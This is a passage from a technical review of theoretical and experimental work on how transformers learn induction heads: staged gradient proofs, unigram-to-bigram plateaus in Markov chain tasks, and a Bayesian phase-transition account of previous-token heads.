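In *How Transformers Get Rich*, Wang, E and colleagues (2024) try to explain the abrupt transition itself. Their network has to learn a fixed rule and an induction head at the same time. The fixed rule corresponds to global n-gram statistics in language models.

Each token is a number drawn from a normal distribution, and the network has two outputs. The first should equal the token two places before the last, which is a very simple 4-gram rule. The second should equal an average of earlier tokens, weighted toward those whose predecessor matches the last token. The parameter α sets how much larger the first target is than the second, and *w* sets how sharply the second target depends on the match.

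The first layer trains alone until it attends only to the preceding token. Then the whole second layer trains together. One of its heads handles the 4-gram rule using only relative positions, and the other handles copying using only content. This training is less staged than in the other proofs, since *m* and *o* can interact.

Within the second stage, the 4-gram rule takes a time that doesn't grow with the context length *L*. The error on the copying target then stays almost constant for a time proportional to

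$$\frac{(1+\alpha)^2\,L\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{w^2}$$

where ε is the size of the starting weights. Wang and colleagues identify two reasons for the gap. The copying head's matching strength is a product of a key weight and a query weight, both of which start near zero, while the 4-gram head's position preference is a single number. This gives the logarithm, as in the two-factor model. The copying target also contributes much less to the loss. With α = 1 and *L* = 40, as in the main simulation, its share at the start is about a fortieth of the 4-gram rule's, so its gradient is weaker too.

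The dependence on context length fits the dilution account. In Muşat and colleagues' equations, starting with a finished first layer shortens the plateau from order *N*² to order *N*. Wang and colleagues also start their second stage with a finished first layer, and they find a plateau proportional to *L*. This comparison suggests that their first stage removes most of the delay before they start measuring the plateau.

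The equations imply the plateau in the second stage, but not that the error falls quickly afterward. The theorem gives the times until the copying error has dropped by 1% and by 99%, and both have the same order of magnitude, so the gap between them could be longer than the plateau.

We can estimate it for a weak target. Let *m* be the product of the key and query weights. Once the output weight has settled, *m* approximately follows

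$$\frac{dm}{dt}=\frac{2\,m\,(w^2-m)}{(1+\alpha)^2L}$$

This is the logistic equation of the two-factor model. In the main simulation, *w* was 0.49 and the weights started at 0.01. With these values, the copying error takes about 800 time units to drop by 1% and another 2,500 to reach a 99% drop, so the fall is about three times as long as the plateau. If the starting weights were a million times smaller, the plateau would be about four times as long as the fall. In the model, the 4-gram rule clearly comes first, but copying arrives abruptly only when the starting weights are extremely small.

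Wang and colleagues also trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text, with both layers learning at the same time rather than in stages. The loss had a clear plateau, and the weights grew in the predicted order. The position weights grew first, and the key and query weights grew slowly and then faster as the loss left the plateau. However, they tracked the total size of these weights and didn't measure induction heads, so the plateau could have had another cause.

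In a version of the toy task with 100-dimensional tokens, plain gradient descent was still on the plateau when the run ended. Adam escaped, but through several smaller plateaus that the theorem doesn't predict.

In the model, the 4-gram head also reads from the first layer, so attention to the preceding token is useful before copying begins. If language models also use their previous-token heads for n-gram statistics, this could explain why the previous-token score rose first in Howe's Pythia data. The theorem can't confirm this explanation, because the schedule fixes the order of the layers.

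### What the schedules put in

| Proof | Order in which the parts train | What sets the length of the flat stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Bietti and colleagues | *o*, then *m*, then *p* | One step per matrix, by choice |
| Nichani and colleagues | *p*, then *m* (*o* fixed) | Length of the first stage, by choice |
| Chen and colleagues | Feed-forward layer, then *p*, then *m* (*o* fixed) | Lengths of the first two stages, by choice |
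| Wang and colleagues | *p*, then *m*, *o* and the 4-gram head together | Derived, but only after *p* is finished |

The proofs reach the circuit, or a generalised form of it, by different routes, so the order in a staged proof is a workable assumption and we can't treat it as a prediction about ordinary training. The freezing experiments by Bietti and colleagues give the best evidence on order in these four papers, because they compare several schedules on one task.

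In the three-parameter models, the fast rise occurs because *p* and *m* speed each other up. Staging also removes this effect, because only one of them trains at a time. The remaining sources of abruptness are the softmax within one layer, the product of separate key and query weights, and the schedule's switch to the next layer.

Supporters of staged proofs can reply that the proofs have a different purpose. The proofs show that gradient descent can find the circuit from weights that don't yet contain it, and they identify the statistical signal that moves each layer's weights toward it. Neither result is obvious. A proof that two layers can express the circuit doesn't show that training will find it, and some runs of Reddy's reduced model did not find it.

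This reply is convincing for Nichani and colleagues, who ask how the first layer discovers the parent and answer with a precise quantity. It is less convincing for Chen and colleagues, whose first-layer heads start close to their final form. It doesn't cover Wang and colleagues' claim to have captured the abrupt transition, because that claim concerns the shape of the curve.

### Work since 2025

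*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) still uses staged training to prove that a two-layer transformer learns to predict Markov chains in context. Like Nichani and colleagues, it trains the first layer until that layer attends to the preceding token, and only then sharpens the second. Its bound on the final loss is almost the same as theirs. Muşat and colleagues avoid stages, but only with perfectly symmetrical data and three free parameters.

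The proofs by Nichani and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues assume that the parents are at the same positions in every sequence, so the first layer can store those positions in its weights. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context* relaxes this assumption by studying chains whose dependencies change from sequence to sequence, so the network has to infer from the context which earlier tokens matter. It proves that a two-layer transformer can do this by averaging over the possible structures, weighted by their probability. The evidence that training finds this method comes from experiments, in which trained transformers approximate it.

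Early gradients also have a simple form for ordinary language. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) approximates the gradients by their leading terms and finds that they consist of three kinds of token statistics. One is the global bigram frequency. Another measures how interchangeable two tokens are, based on whether the same tokens tend to precede them. The last, which enters the gradients of both the key-query and the value matrices, measures how often token *i* comes next when token *j* has occurred earlier in the text:

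$$\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\frac1k\sum_{m=1}^{k}P(\text{token }k+1\text{ is }i,\ \text{token }m\text{ is }j)-\mu_j$$

In this formula, *m* is a position in the text and μⱼ is a correction for token *j*. The factor 1/*k* comes from attending equally to the *k* tokens so far, which gives the same average that trains the output matrix in Bietti and colleagues' first step. When *i* and *j* are the same token, the formula measures how often a token recurs, which is the signal that gets *o* started. When they differ, it measures general associations, such as which words tend to appear near "fish". In ordinary text, the weights therefore receive the copying signal mixed with many associations that lower the loss without an induction circuit.

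## From in-context unigrams to in-context bigrams

A network can lower its loss on a sequence without an induction circuit by counting how often each token has occurred so far. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, designed a task in which this partial solution has an exact form, so they could measure when a transformer uses it and when it switches to a better one. They found signs that the partial solution delays the circuit's formation, whereas in Reddy's task an easy first step helped the circuit form.

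### Three ways to predict a Markov chain

Each training sequence comes from its own Markov chain, which has *k* states, usually two or three, and a transition matrix that gives the probability of each next state given the current one. For every sequence, Edelman and colleagues drew each row of the matrix uniformly at random and then generated 100 tokens. They never reused a matrix, so the network had nothing to memorise. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that this setup assumes unlimited training data.

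A network could simply give every state a probability of 1/*k*. It could also use in-context unigrams, ignoring the order of the states, or in-context bigrams. Suppose the current state *i* has occurred *N*ᵢ times before, and state *j* came next in *c*ᵢⱼ of those cases. The Bayes estimate of the probability that *j* comes next is

$$\hat P(j\mid i)=\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}$$

The 1 and the *k* come from assuming that all rows are equally likely beforehand. With no earlier cases, the estimate is 1/*k*. With two states, if one came next in seven of eight earlier cases, its estimate is 8/10, which is slightly closer to 1/2 than the raw frequency of 7/8.

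A statistical induction head outputs the raw frequency rather than the Bayes estimate. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) describes later work in which a token marking the start of the sequence supplies the missing correction. Suppose this token's attention score exceeds each match's by ln *k*, where *k* is the number of states, and the head copies an even mix of all states from it. After the softmax, the token counts as much as *k* extra matches, one for each state, so the output is exactly the Bayes estimate.

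How much a network gains from bigrams depends on the chain. Here are the average losses for two chains with two states, assuming sequences long enough for the counts to be accurate:

| Chain | Uniform guess | Unigrams | Bigrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state follows itself with probability 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| State 1 follows state 1 with probability 0.9 and state 2 with probability 0.6 | 0.693 | 0.410 | 0.375 |

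In the first chain, each state makes up half of the sequence, so counting them is useless. In the second, state 1 makes up six sevenths of the sequence, so a network that counts tokens gets 89% of the possible improvement, and the induction circuit adds only 0.035 nats.

Averaged over all two-state chains, the three losses are about 0.693, 0.564 and 0.481, so counting tokens gives about 60% of the possible improvement. Counting needs only an even average over the context, which an untrained attention layer already computes.

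### Stages in trained transformers

Edelman and colleagues trained small transformers with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. The loss fell quickly to that of the unigram strategy, fell only slightly for a long time, and then fell quickly again to near the Bayes optimum.

Two models can have the same loss and still make different predictions, so the researchers also measured the KL divergence between the network's predictions and those of each strategy. The KL divergence is the extra loss from predicting with one distribution when another is correct, and it is zero only if the two agree. In the second chain above, the unigram strategy's divergence from the truth is 0.035 nats. Early in training, the network's predictions were closest to the uniform guess. Their divergence from the unigram and bigram strategies then fell, and became much lower for unigrams than for bigrams. At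 the second drop in loss, the divergence from bigrams fell and the divergence from unigrams rose.

At the same time, attention in both layers changed from even to the pattern of a statistical induction head. In one run with three states, this pattern formed after about 92,000 training sequences. Ten runs with different random seeds went through the same stages, but at different times. One-layer transformers never did better than the unigram strategy, even with eight times as much training.

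The evidence for a separate unigram stage is good because it draws on the loss, the model's predictions and runs with several seeds. The evidence is less clear-cut with more states. In that case, Edelman and colleagues had to lengthen the sequences to 200 tokens before the unigram and bigram strategies differed enough to tell the stages apart.

Gibson and colleagues later traced the circuits behind these stages in transformers that also had feed-forward layers. For one connection at a time, they replaced the vector passing along it with its average over a batch and measured how much the predictions changed. In the unigram stage, the first attention layer averaged almost evenly over the sequence, and the first feed-forward layer turned that average directly into a prediction, which barely depended on the current state. When the bigram stage began, the first layer's attention narrowed sharply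 to the preceding token. The two solutions therefore require incompatible attention patterns in the same layer, at least when it has only one head.

Longer dependencies add more stages. When each token depended on the two before it, a transformer with three heads per layer and a context of 200 tokens moved from uniform guesses to unigrams, then bigrams, then trigrams. Models with one head per layer did no better than bigram predictions.

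In this task, lower-order counts stop being useful once the network has enough trigram matches, because each pair of tokens has its own independent rule. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) also considers chains in which contexts with the same ending have related rules. Bigram counts then remain useful when a particular pair of tokens has rarely occurred, so a good predictor should combine them with trigram counts, and a partial solution based on bigram counts can be part of the final one. Natural language is probably closer to this case.

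### A minimal model and its first two gradient steps

To explain the stages, Edelman and colleagues reduced the transformer to a list of weights *v* for the first layer and a small matrix *W* for the second. The model scores each possible next state *i* at position *T* by

$$f_i=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1[x_t=i]\;\sum_{d=0}^{t-1}v_d\,W_{x_T,\,x_{t-d}}$$

The outer sum runs over all earlier occurrences of *i*. The weight *v*_d determines how strongly the first layer copies the token from *d* positions back, and *W* determines how well the copied token matches the current one.

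If only *v*₁ is non-zero and *W* is the identity matrix, *f*ᵢ counts how often *i* has followed the current state, which is the bigram solution. If only *v*₀ is non-zero and all entries of *W* are equal, *f*ᵢ counts how often *i* has occurred overall. The amount by which *v*₁ exceeds the other weights corresponds to *p*, and the amount by which *W*'s diagonal entries exceed its other entries corresponds to *m*. The model has no output parameter *o*. The preprint version also has no softmax, while the conference version applies one to the first layer's weights.

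The preprint calculates the first two steps of gradient descent for two states, starting with all the weights in each layer equal. It uses a margin loss, which penalises each wrong state unless its score is below the right state's by a set margin. With a large enough margin, the loss stays in its linear range, so the averages can be worked out exactly.

In the first step, the diagonal entries of *W* grow in proportion to 0.045 and the others in proportion to 0.011. The second layer therefore starts to prefer matches before the first layer has learned where to look. To leading order, the push on the entry that links the current state *i* to an earlier state *j* is the average over all chains of

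$$\pi_i\,\pi_j\,(\pi_1-\pi_2)\left(P_{i1}-\tfrac12\right)$$

where π is the share of each state in the long run and *P*ᵢ₁ is the probability that state 1 follows state *i*. Take a chain in which state 1 usually follows itself. State 1 is then likely to be common as well, so π₁² is much larger than π₁π₂ and the diagonal entry gets most of the push. Oddly, the matching step gets its start from unigram statistics, since this term is zero if both states are equally common.

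The first layer learns nothing useful in this step. The update is largest for *v*₀, the weight for the current position, and shrinks smoothly with distance. With 100 tokens, the update to *v*₁ is about 98% as large as the update to *v*₀, and the update to the weight for 50 positions back is about a quarter as large as the update to *v*₀.

In the second step, the bias in *W* changes the first layer's gradient. The part due to this bias is proportional to about 0.125 for *v*₁ and 0.102 for *v*₀, so with long enough sequences the preceding position gets the largest weight. (The appendix prints one term of the larger number with the wrong sign, but its conclusion is right.) The order is again *m* before *p*, as in the freezing experiments by Bietti and colleagues. Edelman and colleagues saw the same order clearly when training the minimal model, but say the evidence from transformers is less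 clear.

The calculation also makes a prediction that nobody would have guessed from the task. Only the preceding token matters for predicting the next one, yet the first layer should also start attending three, five and seven positions back. For chains in which both states have the same probability of following themselves, the push at each distance works out as follows, apart from a factor that declines slowly with distance:

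| Positions back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative push | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/5 | 0 | 1/7 |

The push vanishes at even distances because repeating and alternating chains cancel out, which is also why *g* vanished in the two-token example for Nichani and colleagues' gradient.

Edelman and colleagues also found this alternating pattern in the first layer of real transformers, at the nearest positions, shortly before the second drop in loss. With two states, it was visible after 64,000 sequences. This is good evidence that the minimal model has the right gradient signal for the first layer, because the pattern is useless for the task and the researchers had no reason to expect it without the model.

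The minimal model reproduces the plateau much less well. Edelman and colleagues' training curves show that it reached the bigram solution but spent far less time at the unigram solution than the transformer did, if any. The researchers suggest that a plateau could arise if the second layer's gradient is small, because *W* would then stay nearly uniform while *v*₀ grows, and that combination is the unigram solution.

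The earlier models offer some likely reasons. The minimal model merges the key and query matrices, has no output or value weights to learn, and doesn't normalise the second layer's attention. Each simplification removes something that lengthened the plateau in other models. So the minimal model explains which signal reaches each layer, but not why a transformer's loss plateaus for so long before it falls.

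Edelman and colleagues also proved that two steps are enough to reach the bigram solution, but only if the data change in between. The first step uses random chains. The second uses chains in which both states repeat with the same probability, which is within a small distance ε of one half, so unigrams don't help predict the next state. The second step also includes weight decay strong enough to erase what the second layer learned in the first step, after that learning has shaped the first layer's gradient. The researchers compare this procedure to a curriculum, in which a learner gets selected examples in a planned order. Ordinary training doesn't change the data this way, so the proof doesn't show that it would get through both stages this quickly.

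The learning rates in the proof suggest why the second stage is slow. The rate is of order 1/*T*² in the first step and 1/*T* in the second, so with a single fixed rate, the second step would take on the order of *T* times as long. The main text swaps the two rates, but the appendix, which contains the proof, is consistent with the experiments.

### Why the gradient almost vanishes at a partial solution

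The minimal model doesn't explain why training slows down at the unigram solution in particular. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) proves that in a richer model the gradient at such solutions goes to zero as the context gets longer. The result covers all the lower-order solutions, from unigrams upwards, for chains in which each token depends on the previous *n* − 1 tokens, for any *n*.

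The argument starts from a general formula for the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss. For any parameter θ,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}=\mathbb E\left[\sum_i\big(\hat p_i-p_i\big)\,\frac{\partial\log\hat p_i}{\partial\theta}\right]$$

where *p̂*ᵢ is the predicted probability of token *i* and *p*ᵢ the true one. The bracket is the prediction error, and the factor after it measures how sensitive the prediction is to the parameter. The gradient can be zero even if the errors are large, provided that they cancel in the average.

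The second chain from the table shows how. The unigram strategy always predicts state 1 with probability 0.857. After state 1 the true probability is 0.9, so the prediction is too low by 0.043. After state 2 it is 0.6, so the prediction is too high by 0.257. But state 1 is six times as common as state 2, and the weighted errors cancel exactly:

$$\tfrac67\,(-0.043)+\tfrac17\,(0.257)=0$$

If changing a parameter slightly has the same effect after state 1 as after state 2, that parameter's gradient is zero. The network could reduce both errors only by making its prediction depend on the current state, and no small change in a single weight does that.

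Varre and colleagues showed that this condition almost holds in a two-layer attention network. Each first-layer head can copy the token at one distance, and the second layer attends to positions where the copied tokens match the recent ones. They turned the full solution into a lower-order one by setting to zero the value weights of the heads for the more distant tokens, along with the second-layer weights that read those heads' output.

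Two properties then make the sensitivity independent of the ignored tokens. First, the value weights of the switched-off heads and the second-layer weights that act on their output are both zero, so changing either set alone has no effect. This is the same saddle point as in the product model, where both factors are zero. Second, the softmax barely responds at positions that get almost no attention, so only the matched positions contribute to the gradient, and these all share the same short history.

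For the solution that uses the last *k* − 1 tokens, the size of the gradient is

$$\lVert\nabla L\rVert=\sqrt c\;\mathbb E\left[O\!\left(\lVert p-\hat p_k\rVert^2\right)\right]+O\!\left(T\sqrt c\,e^{-c}\right)$$

Here *c* sets how sharply the heads attend, *p̂*ₖ denotes the frequencies counted in the context, and *p* denotes the true probabilities given the same short history. The last term vanishes quickly as attention sharpens. The other reflects sampling error in the counts, which shrinks as the context grows. Varre and colleagues call these solutions near-stationary because the gradient is exactly zero only in the limit.

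How near depends on how fast the counting errors shrink. The paper says they decay exponentially with sequence length, which seems too optimistic because the average squared error of a frequency counted over *N* independent cases is proportional to 1/*N*. The gradient would still vanish as sequences grow longer, but at 100 tokens it could be far from negligible. Gibson and colleagues' results also point towards slow decay, since the weak biases that start the circuit in their model shrink as 1/*N* and (log *N*)/*N*. Slower decay would also better explain why real plateaus end, because an exponentially shrinking gradient would leave almost nothing except noise and curvature to end them.

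Varre and colleagues trained their network on trigrams, with five possible tokens, sequences of 32 tokens and two heads in the first layer. The loss again fell in steps. Both heads first attended evenly to everything. On the next plateau, both attended to the preceding token, and the network predicted like a bigram counter. Finally, one head shifted its attention to the token two positions back. The theorem's construction for the bigram plateau switches the spare head off instead of having it duplicate the other. Varre and colleagues argue that duplicate heads are also compatible with a near-stationary point, so the theory is compatible with the result, though it didn't predict which version training would reach.

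The theorem also doesn't predict the order of the stages. According to the paper, a solution that matches only the token two positions back can be near-stationary too, under certain assumptions, and in these chains the preceding token has no special importance. The loss landscape therefore has more possible stopping places than training visits. More generally, the theorem describes the landscape at chosen points but, as Varre and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't show whether training reaches them, how long it stays there or how it leaves. Yüksel and colleagues later studied how several heads move from one plateau to the next in a simpler task that depends only on positions. They argue that researchers have to train the value and attention weights together, because freezing some of them hides how the heads affect each other.

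### Does a partial solution help or delay?

A plateau at the unigram loss doesn't show whether the induction circuit would have formed sooner without unigrams. To test this, Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on two datasets in the conference version. One contained only chains in which both states are equally common in the long run, so that counting tokens is useless. In the other, a quarter of the sequences came from a source of independent tokens, for which counting tokens is the best strategy. They tested both groups of transformers on the original task, with all kinds of chains. The loss fell much faster when the training data had no sequences of independent tokens. The preprint reports the same trend over a range of datasets, and the long plateau disappeared when unigrams carried little information.

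The researchers conclude that unigrams "may delay" the bigram solution, and contrast this with theoretical work by Abbe and colleagues in which simple partial solutions speed up learning. The word "may" is appropriate because changing the data also changed other things.

In the preprint's datasets, the two rows of the transition matrix are nearly equal at one end of the range and nearly opposite at the other. Removing the unigram signal therefore makes bigrams more useful. On average, bigrams improve on unigrams by about 0.083 nats for fully random two-state chains and about 0.193 nats for chains in which both states are equally common. This stronger bigram signal would speed up learning even if unigrams did no harm.

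The conference version makes a better comparison because the useful sequences are of the same kind in both datasets. But the mixed dataset has a quarter fewer of them. If the wait is inversely proportional to the strength of the signal, this alone would make the wait a third longer, so only a delay beyond that is evidence that unigrams interfere.

The minimal model partly supports interference. With fully random chains, the first gradient step pushes the first layer towards the current position, with a strength that grows with sequence length. Without a unigram signal, this push disappears at leading order. The second layer's off-diagonal entries also stop growing, so its preference for matches is purer. However, the signal is also weaker, because the diagonal then grows roughly in proportion to *T* instead of *T*². The calculation alone doesn't establish which effect matters more.

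Reddy got the opposite result when he removed the partial solution by putting every label in every sequence, and so did Nguyen and Reddy in their similar test. These experiments don't contradict those of Edelman and colleagues, because the partial solutions train different parts of the network:

| | Reddy | Edelman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Partial solution | Guess among the labels in the context | Predict the states that are common in the context |
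| What it trains | The output step, *o* | The output weights, but also the first layer's attention to the wrong position |
| Is *o* already finished at the start? | No | No in the transformer, but yes in the minimal model |
| Signal left when the partial solution is useless | None at the starting point | Weak correlations between nearby tokens |
| Effect of removing it | Learning is slow and often fails | Learning is faster |

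The most important difference is probably that Edelman and colleagues' task still provides some signal for learning *o*. In Reddy's test, *o* has no slope at the start. In a Markov chain with equally common states, the tokens two, four and six positions back match the next token slightly more often than not, averaged over all chains. An untrained second layer weakly picks up this pattern, so training moves *o* slightly in the right direction. Edelman and colleagues' transformers could therefore do without unigrams, while Reddy's network had nothing to replace its easy first step.

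Guessing among the labels requires nothing in particular from the first layer, so *p* can grow from a neutral starting point. In the minimal model, by contrast, the unigram signal pushes the first layer towards the current position, and later training has to overcome that bias. In a network with several heads, another head could learn to attend to the preceding token, which would reduce the conflict.

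Present evidence suggests that a partial solution helps if it trains a part that the circuit needs and that has no other source of gradient, but delays the circuit if it pushes a shared part in the wrong direction. Nobody has tested this rule directly on the Markov chain task. If the rule holds, unigrams would no longer help train a transformer whose output and value weights were fixed in their finished form, and removing unigrams should speed up learning even more than it did in Edelman and colleagues' experiments.

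## A Bayesian account in which copying appears at a critical amount of data

The models so far track how long each part of the circuit takes to form during training. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) instead study which attention pattern is most probable once a network has fitted a given number of training sequences, without modelling training time. They cover only the first half of the induction circuit, the previous-token head, which they call a copy head. They conclude that with softmax attention, this head appears in a phase transition in the strict physical sense, at a critical amount of data and with no earlier sign of it.

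### Three ways for a minimum to move

Physicists describe a system's state by an order parameter, a number that tells its phases apart. Here it could be the strength of attention to the preceding token. Call it *x*, and suppose that the system settles at the lowest point of an energy curve *E*(*x*). The shape of the curve depends on a control parameter *r*, which an experimenter can change. Three simple curves show three kinds of change as *r* falls through zero:

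$$E_1=(1+r)\,x^2-2x^4+x^6,\qquad E_2=r\,x^2+x^4,\qquad E_3=r\,x^2+x^4-0.01\,x$$

The table gives the position of the lowest point. The first two curves are symmetrical, so they have a matching point at −*x*.

| *r* | *E*₁ (first-order) | *E*₂ (second-order) | *E*₃ (crossover) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| −0.1 | 1.02 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
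| −0.5 | 1.09 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In a first-order transition, the position of the lowest point jumps. Before *r* falls to zero, *E*₁ has a second minimum near *x* = 1, but it is higher than the one at *x* = 0. The two are equally deep at *r* = 0, and the one near *x* = 1 is deeper once *r* is negative. The minimum at *x* = 0 remains until *r* = −1, so a system can stay there for a while, as very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point.

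In a second-order transition, the lowest point moves away from zero continuously, but a graph of its position against *r* has a kink at *r* = 0. The bottom of the curve flattens as *r* approaches zero, so a noisy system fluctuates more and more widely, which gives warning of the transition.

In a crossover, the lowest point moves quickly but smoothly, without a jump or a kink. The small tilt in *E*₃ keeps that point away from zero throughout.

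Strictly, only an infinitely large system has a phase transition. The probability of finding a noisy system at *x* is proportional to *e*^(−Λ*E*), where Λ grows with the size of the system. If Λ is finite, the system divides its time between two minima when their values of *E* are nearly equal, which makes the jump gradual.

A measured time scale can't show whether an ability appeared abruptly or gradually. Suppose one ability appears in a jump at 10*L* training steps, where *L* is the sequence length, and another rises smoothly between 5*L* and 15*L*. Both have a time scale proportional to *L*. Lavie and colleagues make this point about the *N*² law in the proof by Muşat and colleagues, which is compatible with either kind of change.

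We can tell a phase transition from a smooth crossover by increasing the size of the system and checking whether the change becomes sharper relative to its position. Researchers have begun to do this for grokking, a network's delayed switch from memorising its training examples to solving new ones. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) varies the system size, tests whether a smooth crossover can be ruled out, and treats the order of the transition as a separate question. Results so far differ. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) derives a first-order transition in two solvable cases. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) compares eight model sizes and reports a different kind of transition, in which the effective dimension of bursts in the gradient passes through 1.

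### One attention head and a posterior

In the task of Lavie and colleagues, each sequence has *L* tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of size *V*. The network has to output the previous token at every position except the first, where it has to output the last token of the sequence. It has one attention layer with one head, a merged key-query matrix and an output matrix. It has no causal mask, so it can also attend to later positions.

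In this Bayesian theory, each weight has a normal distribution centred on zero before any data are seen. This prior makes large weights improbable. The posterior is the probability of each setting of the weights given *P* training sequences, assuming that the training targets contain some random noise. Many settings produce the same attention pattern, so Lavie and colleagues add up their probabilities to get a posterior over attention patterns alone. The negative logarithm of this posterior serves as the energy, and *P* is the control parameter.

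An attention pattern has *L*² entries. But the tokens are random and no position is special, so they assume that the pattern is a mixture of two simple ones:

$$G=c_{\text{unif}}\,\frac{\text{(attend to every position)}}{L}+c_{\text{prev}}\,\frac{\text{(attend to the preceding position)}}{\sqrt L}$$

These two numbers are the order parameters. In trained softmax networks, the two patterns accounted for nearly all of the attention matrix. Lavie and colleagues did one step of the reduction numerically. They couldn't derive three coefficients in the prior's contribution, so they fitted them to direct calculations for short sequences.

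Merging the key and query matrices is less of a problem here than in theories of the plateau, because the posterior doesn't depend on the training path, and separate matrices give the same prior over attention patterns as long as the vectors are much longer than the sequence.

*A phase transition between positional and semantic learning in a solvable model* (2024) is an earlier paper that also uses the amount of data as the control parameter. As that amount changes, the best solution for an attention layer switches between attending by position and attending by meaning.

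### Why softmax attention jumps

Softmax attention ignores any amount added equally to all scores, so *c*_unif has no effect. That leaves one number, the lead of the preceding token's score over the others, which is the previous-token parameter *p*. Let *a* be the attention to the preceding token and *b* the attention to each other token. If we set the typical sizes of the weights to 1 and write the formula in terms of *p*, the energy for long sequences is

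$$E(p)=p^2-\frac{P}{\sigma^2L}\cdot\frac{V-1}{V}\cdot\frac{a^2}{a^2+(L-1)\,b^2+\sigma^2V/P}$$

$$a=\frac{e^p}{e^p+L-1},\qquad b=\frac{1}{e^p+L-1}$$

where σ² sets the amount of noise. The posterior probability is proportional to *e* raised to −*E* times a large number, 375 in the main experiments. A difference of 0.02 in *E* then makes one pattern about 1,800 times as probable as another.

The first term comes from the prior and penalises a large *p*. The second comes from the data and rewards attention to the right token, in proportion to the number of training sequences. The last fraction divides the right token's squared weight by the sum of all the squared weights plus a noise term. It is small when attention is spread evenly and close to 1 when copying is perfect.

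Both minima exist because the softmax responds unevenly to increases in a score. Near *p* = 0, moving *p* away from 0 improves the fit to the data only slightly, so the penalty keeps *p* near 0. Farther from 0, the improvement in fit can outweigh the penalty.

We can estimate the critical amount of data from this. When the preceding token gets a share of about 1/√*L*, its squared weight equals that of all other tokens combined, and the fraction is about one half. This requires *p* ≈ ½ ln *L*, at a cost of ¼(ln *L*)². Leaving out the factor for *V*, the reward matches that cost when

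$$P\approx\tfrac12\,\sigma^2L\,(\ln L)^2$$

This is also the limit of the more detailed estimate by Lavie and colleagues for long sequences. Their main experiments use *L* = 25, *V* = 5 and σ² = 1.2, and they put the transition at about 300 sequences. Their approximate formula gives about 250. Solving the energy numerically, with a factor of 0.96 on *p*² to correct for the short sequences, gives about 276:

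| Training sequences | Attention to preceding token at the weak minimum | At the strong minimum | Deeper minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4% | – | weak |
| 250 | 5% | – | weak |
| 276 | 6% | 19% | equal |
| 300 | – | 22% | strong |
| 800 | – | 36% | strong |

When the head appears, its attention to the preceding token jumps from 6% to only 19%, then keeps growing smoothly. The jump is still useful because the output matrix can amplify what the head retrieves. The head's usefulness depends on how clearly the right token stands out from the rest, and the fraction in the formula rises from about 0.05 to 0.41.

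### Why linear attention does not

Without the softmax, a head with zero scores passes on nothing, so the network has to learn even a plain average over the context.

Both order parameters now matter. The energy stays the same if both change sign, because the output matrix can change sign too. With little data, the energy is lowest at zero and the network doesn't use its context. At a first threshold, the energy starts to curve downwards from zero in the direction of *c*_unif, and its minimum moves continuously away from zero, as in *E*₂. The network begins to average over the whole context, much like the unigram stage in Edelman and colleagues' task.

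Copying then grows in a crossover. The energy contains a term that couples the two order parameters, so a non-zero *c*_unif acts on *c*_prev like the tilt in *E*₃. No symmetry is left to break, so *c*_prev rises smoothly around the second threshold.

| Change | How the threshold grows | Main example | Effect of doubling *L* | Effect of doubling *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention: averaging | *V*² | 23 | none | ×4 |
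| Linear attention: copying | *L*^(3/2) *V*^(1/2) | 322 | ×2.8 | ×1.4 |
| Softmax attention: copying | *L* (ln *L*)² | about 300 | almost ×3 | slight |

For long sequences, softmax attention needs about √(*LV*) times less data to start copying, ignoring logarithmic factors. At *L* = 25 these factors cancel most of the advantage, and both kinds of attention start copying at around 300 sequences. The main experiments therefore show the difference in abruptness clearly, but give little evidence about which kind needs less data.

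### What the experiments test

Lavie and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 14 training-set sizes, from 1 to 800 sequences. They first used Adam, then switched to Langevin sampling, which is gradient descent with weight decay and added noise. Given enough time, Langevin sampling visits each setting of the weights in proportion to its posterior probability.

Results from both methods closely matched the predicted order parameters. With softmax attention, *c*_prev's counterpart jumped and the loss dropped suddenly near 300 sequences. With linear attention, the loss fell early, levelled off and then fell again more slowly. The boundaries also moved as predicted when the researchers changed *L* and *V*, although the appendix lists settings only for *L* = 25 and *V* = 5.

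The Adam and Langevin results are not fully independent, because every Langevin run started from weights that Adam had found. If the noise was too weak to move a run from one minimum to the other, the run would have stayed at the minimum Adam had found. For linear attention, some Adam runs got stuck at a higher loss, and the researchers excluded them from the Adam results based on loss alone, without looking at the order parameters. This is a reasonable way to find the lowest minimum, which is what the theory describes, but ordinary training does not discard runs that get stuck.

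The paper puts the first transition in linear attention at about 23 sequences in its theory but at about 100 in its description of the experiments. The lower value is better supported, because the formula gives 22.8 with the main settings and an appendix reports that attention departs from zero at around 20 sequences. The value of 100 is one of the training-set sizes chosen for an illustration, and at that size the network is already averaging over its context. The researchers tested 20, 60 and 100 sequences but nothing between 20 and 60, so the data can't locate the transition precisely.

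The evidence for two coexisting softmax minima is also limited. By the formula above, they coexist only between about 266 and 296 sequences, and 275 is the only tested size in that range. All softmax runs reached the lower minimum, but most of the tested sizes had only one minimum.

Longer sequences would give a harder test. Near even attention, *a* is about *e*^*p*/*L*, and the energy simplifies to

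$$E\approx p^2-\frac{P}{\sigma^2L^2}\cdot\frac{V-1}{V}\,e^{2p}$$

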